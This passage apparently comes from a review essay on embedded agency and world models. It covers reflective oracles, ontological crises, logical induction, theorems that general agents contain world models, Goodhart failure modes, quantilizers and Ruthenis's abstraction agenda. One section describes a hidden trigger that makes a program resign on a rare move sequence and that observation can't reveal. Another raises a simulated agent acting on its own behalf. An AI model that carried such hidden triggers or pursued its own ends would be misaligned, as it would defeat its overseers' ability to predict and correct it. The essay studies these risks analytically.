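Demski and Garrabrant compare the underlying problem to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and build the road differently, so no definite map can be right. Game theorists deal with this problem in rock-paper-scissors by having each player choose each move with probability 1/3. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, extend this approach to agents that reason about one another. These imaginary devices answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device, and answer randomly where any definite answer would contradict itself. With an oracle, such agents can have consistent beliefs, but they need unlimited processing power, which Emmy doesn't have.

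### Goals when the ontology changes

The goal of winning at chess refers to positions on a board, so it stays the same if engineers move the program to a new kind of chip or physicists revise their theory of electrons. If Emmy had described the goal as a high voltage on a certain wire, she would need a new description for every new machine.

Demski and Garrabrant think people's values can survive radical changes in our understanding of physics because everything people value exists only in high-level models. The alternative is an ontological crisis, in which an agent finds that something it values doesn't appear in a better model of the world. They would also like a theory of what happens to values when the high level itself changes, but don't offer one.

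Some such changes are easy to predict. Suppose a patient trying to lower total cholesterol learns that it has two parts and that only LDL causes heart disease. The patient will presumably switch to lowering LDL, because the original goal was only a means of avoiding heart disease. Changes to a final goal are harder to predict, because there is no further purpose to guide the translation. Someone who leaves out milk for a house spirit, then stops believing in spirits, might give up the habit or keep it out of tradition. Emmy can't tell which from the person's old description of the goal.

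Natural latents only partly help. The guarantee that a later theory can reconstruct them assumes that it makes the same predictions as the old theory, but an ontological crisis often begins because the old theory's predictions were wrong.

### Questions a small reasoner can answer

Emmy might have a complete copy of the chess program and still not know its next move, because she can't work through 100 billion instructions. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow for it, because an ideal Bayesian already knows all those consequences.

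Simply assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and updating on each new proof doesn't work. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory. The true theory is then missing from the reasoner's hypotheses, so realizability fails again and the beliefs swing wildly. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an early attempt at a better method. It relaxes the requirement that no sequence of bets could ever exploit the reasoner, considering only bets that can be worked out quickly.

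The player level therefore does more than save memory. Emmy can use it to answer questions that she could answer from the lower levels only in principle. She can be confident that a strong computer will beat her without knowing any of its moves, and if she could predict every move, she could play as well as it does. This kind of trust in a more capable agent or a future self is called Vingean reflection. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to planning a driving route through an unfamiliar city without planning one's steps. The formal results so far cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for a result that is good enough.

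### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

So far we have assumed that the agent has a model of the world for Emmy to represent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently general agent must have one. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such a model, because an agent can react directly to the world.

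"General agents contain world models" assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent sees the state exactly and has at least two actions, that the rules for how states change stay constant, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

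Under these assumptions, somebody who knows only how the agent acts on each goal can estimate the probability p of any transition between states with an error of at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The mouse on the ice slips a quarter of the time. A researcher gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can go left first and then slip at most k times in the next hundred runs, or go right first and then slip more than k times. A competent mouse will go left when k is large and right when k is small. It will switch near k = 25, so the researcher can infer the chance of slipping from the value of k at which it switches.

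If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the researcher can estimate this chance to within about 0.065. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound is almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about such rare events. An agent that can achieve only immediate goals needs no model. Richens and colleagues prove that a researcher can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if it always acts optimally.

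They also tested the method in a random world of 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The method still recovered an accurate model on average, and the error fell as goal depth increased, in the same way as the theorem's bound.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. For example, suppose the mouse can meet its goal either by going left and then slipping once, or by going right and then staying upright s times in a row. Going left succeeds with probability 0.25. Going right succeeds with probability 0.32 for s = 4 and 0.24 for s = 5, so an optimal mouse goes right when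 s = 4 and left when s = 5. This switch alone shows that the chance of slipping is between 0.245 and 0.276.

Each paper begins with a single list of states, and the theorem is about transitions between those states, so neither paper shows that an agent has models at several levels. The theorem would apply at a high level if the high-level variables had closed dynamics under the agent's actions. For example, someone who could achieve every goal about whether the cat is indoors would need a model of "indoors" and "outdoors", but not necessarily of the individual rooms. The theorem doesn't explain why an agent would have goals at one level instead of another.

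Cifuentes's result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After choosing an option, the agent can move at random until it succeeds, perhaps without ever knowing that it has, so it needs the true probabilities only for its first choice. If the goals refer to observations instead, Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. How much detail an agent must learn therefore depends on the terms in which its goals are expressed. This fits the view that high-level models are enough for agents with high-level goals, but it also means that agents with different kinds of goals may need different models.

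The theorem is of limited practical help to Emmy. It doesn't apply to her chess computer, which has only one goal. Richens and colleagues also caution that they recover the world's actual dynamics, and don't show that the agent uses a model to plan. They give another version that recovers the agent's beliefs, right or wrong, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to them. But the researcher has to see how the agent responds to many artificial goals, and Emmy can't assign goals to her neighbour.

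### When optimisation breaks a summary

Physical noise hides the effect of a cat's hair movements from a distant mouse, but a tiny detail inside an agent can determine what happens far away. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* considers systems that reliably steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states. Such a detail can determine which states those are. For example, if someone reverses one sign in the chess program's scoring rule, the program will favour moves that help it lose.

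That detail would soon become obvious because it affects nearly every move, but other details stay hidden until they matter. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that makes the computer resign after a particular series of moves that comes up by chance in one game in 100,000. If Emmy watched 10,000 games, she would have a 90% chance of never seeing it happen, but the programmer could trigger it in every game. She couldn't predict it from any summary of the computer's past behaviour, so she would have to inspect the program.

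Optimisation can also make a good summary fail. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish several ways in which this happens, two of which are particularly troublesome for high-level models:

- Extremal: strong optimisation leads to unusual states where the regularity no longer holds. Players with more pieces usually win, but a program that cares only about capturing pieces will sooner or later leave its king undefended.
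- Adversarial: another agent deliberately exploits the gap between the summary and the truth, as the opponent does who aims for repetitions.

Both are hard to detect in advance, because the summary may work perfectly until the optimisation becomes strong enough.

Work on cautious agents suggests how to adjust a stated error for this. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction f of a trusted set of actions, instead of always taking the top one. If the scores are wrong by c on average over the whole set, the quantilizer overestimates its results by at most c/f on average. The same arithmetic applies to Emmy's player-level model, which is wrong about one ordinary game in a hundred. If an opponent can restrict play to a fiftieth of ordinary games, the model may be wrong about as many as half of them, and if the opponent can restrict play to a hundredth, it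 may be wrong about all of them.

Emmy can infer little about a world that contains a strong optimiser from an error measured under ordinary conditions, unless she knows how selective the optimiser can be. Demski and Garrabrant add that it is unclear where a trusted set of actions would come from, or how to estimate the average error over it.

### Building a standalone world model

Ruthenis's agenda is the most direct attempt to build a multi-level model. He wants a procedure that turns data into a model of the world written in symbols, arranged in levels, and understandable in roughly the way a huge computer program is. The model would not be part of an agent. He hopes people could use it to find ways to make advanced AI safe or to enhance human intelligence.

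The agenda assumes that the universe is "well-abstracting", meaning that people can understand it in steps, each of which is simple once they have understood the earlier ones. Ruthenis's evidence is that people understand biology, economies and large programs in this way, although they can hold only a few things in mind at once. This shows that some of the world is well-abstracting, but it is weaker evidence about the rest, since people may have made most progress where the steps were simple.

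His method is compression. If several low-level variables repeat the same information, a short description will state it once, in a higher-level variable. To keep the result readable, he would measure length in a language that people already understand, such as Python. If an unfamiliar language described the world better, the procedure would first have to define that language in Python, and the shortest definition should again use simple steps.

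One of Ruthenis's readers objected that if the fundamental laws are simple, the laws and the starting conditions already determine everything, so adding higher levels makes the description longer. Ruthenis offered a $20 reward for the objection and answered that nobody can state the starting conditions exactly. In a chaotic world, ever finer details of those conditions come to matter, and describing later high-level events may be a shorter way to specify them. He called this reasoning "pretty raw".

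The chess computer illustrates the objection. The shortest exact description of its games is the program plus its opponents' moves, and "it wants to win" adds nothing to that description. The player level is valuable because it gives quick answers, but a measure of length alone doesn't account for speed. Another reader suggested a measure that limits memory, which might favour descriptions with several levels. Some limit of this kind seems essential for Emmy's purposes.

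Ruthenis divides the work into three problems:

| Problem | Task | Status in 2025, according to Ruthenis |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-learning | Find the high-level variable that a given set of low-level variables implements | Well-developed theory |
| "Truesight" | Recognise a known abstraction when it appears in different low-level variables | Understood conceptually but not formalised |
| Dataset-assembly | Divide raw data into samples that share a structure | Hardly begun |

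The first two parts depend on each other, because a procedure can't learn an abstraction without many examples of it, and can't recognise the examples without already knowing some abstractions. Dataset-assembly is meant to break this circle, but it is the part with the least theory behind it. Ruthenis's optimistic estimate of three to five years for the whole project therefore has little support.

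A researcher in program induction, the study of inferring programs from data, thought the agenda would need a revolution in that field. Ruthenis replied that new tools can make an old problem easier, and gave the example of people trying to breed faster horses before the car was invented. The researcher answered that program induction already uses neural networks and hierarchical representations, and asked whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis offered to explain his optimism privately, partly because a powerful compression method could also help people build dangerous AI.

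Another critic argued that a good world model needs an agent to guide it, because there is no end of things to learn. For example, someone who cared enough about wrinkled shirts could discover far more about them than anyone has ever known. Ruthenis answered that people could choose the data, and that a model can store simple concepts and combine them only on request, as a person can imagine a triangular light bulb without having the idea already in memory. This is sensible, but it means the users' goals determine much of what the model contains.

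The objection that matters most for Emmy is that agents shape so much of the world that an accurate model has to include them. The critic worried about safety, since a detailed enough simulation of a clever agent might act on its own behalf. Ruthenis's simplest answer is to leave agents out of the data and model only areas such as physics or biology. That may be enough for some of his purposes, but it would leave out what Emmy most needs to predict. He also suggests that the model could represent agents abstractly without simulating them in detail, much as a mathematician can write sin x instead of adding up an infinite series. Emmy does the same when she treats the chess computer as a player. But somebody would first have to find a comparable shortcut for people, and the agenda doesn't yet contain one.
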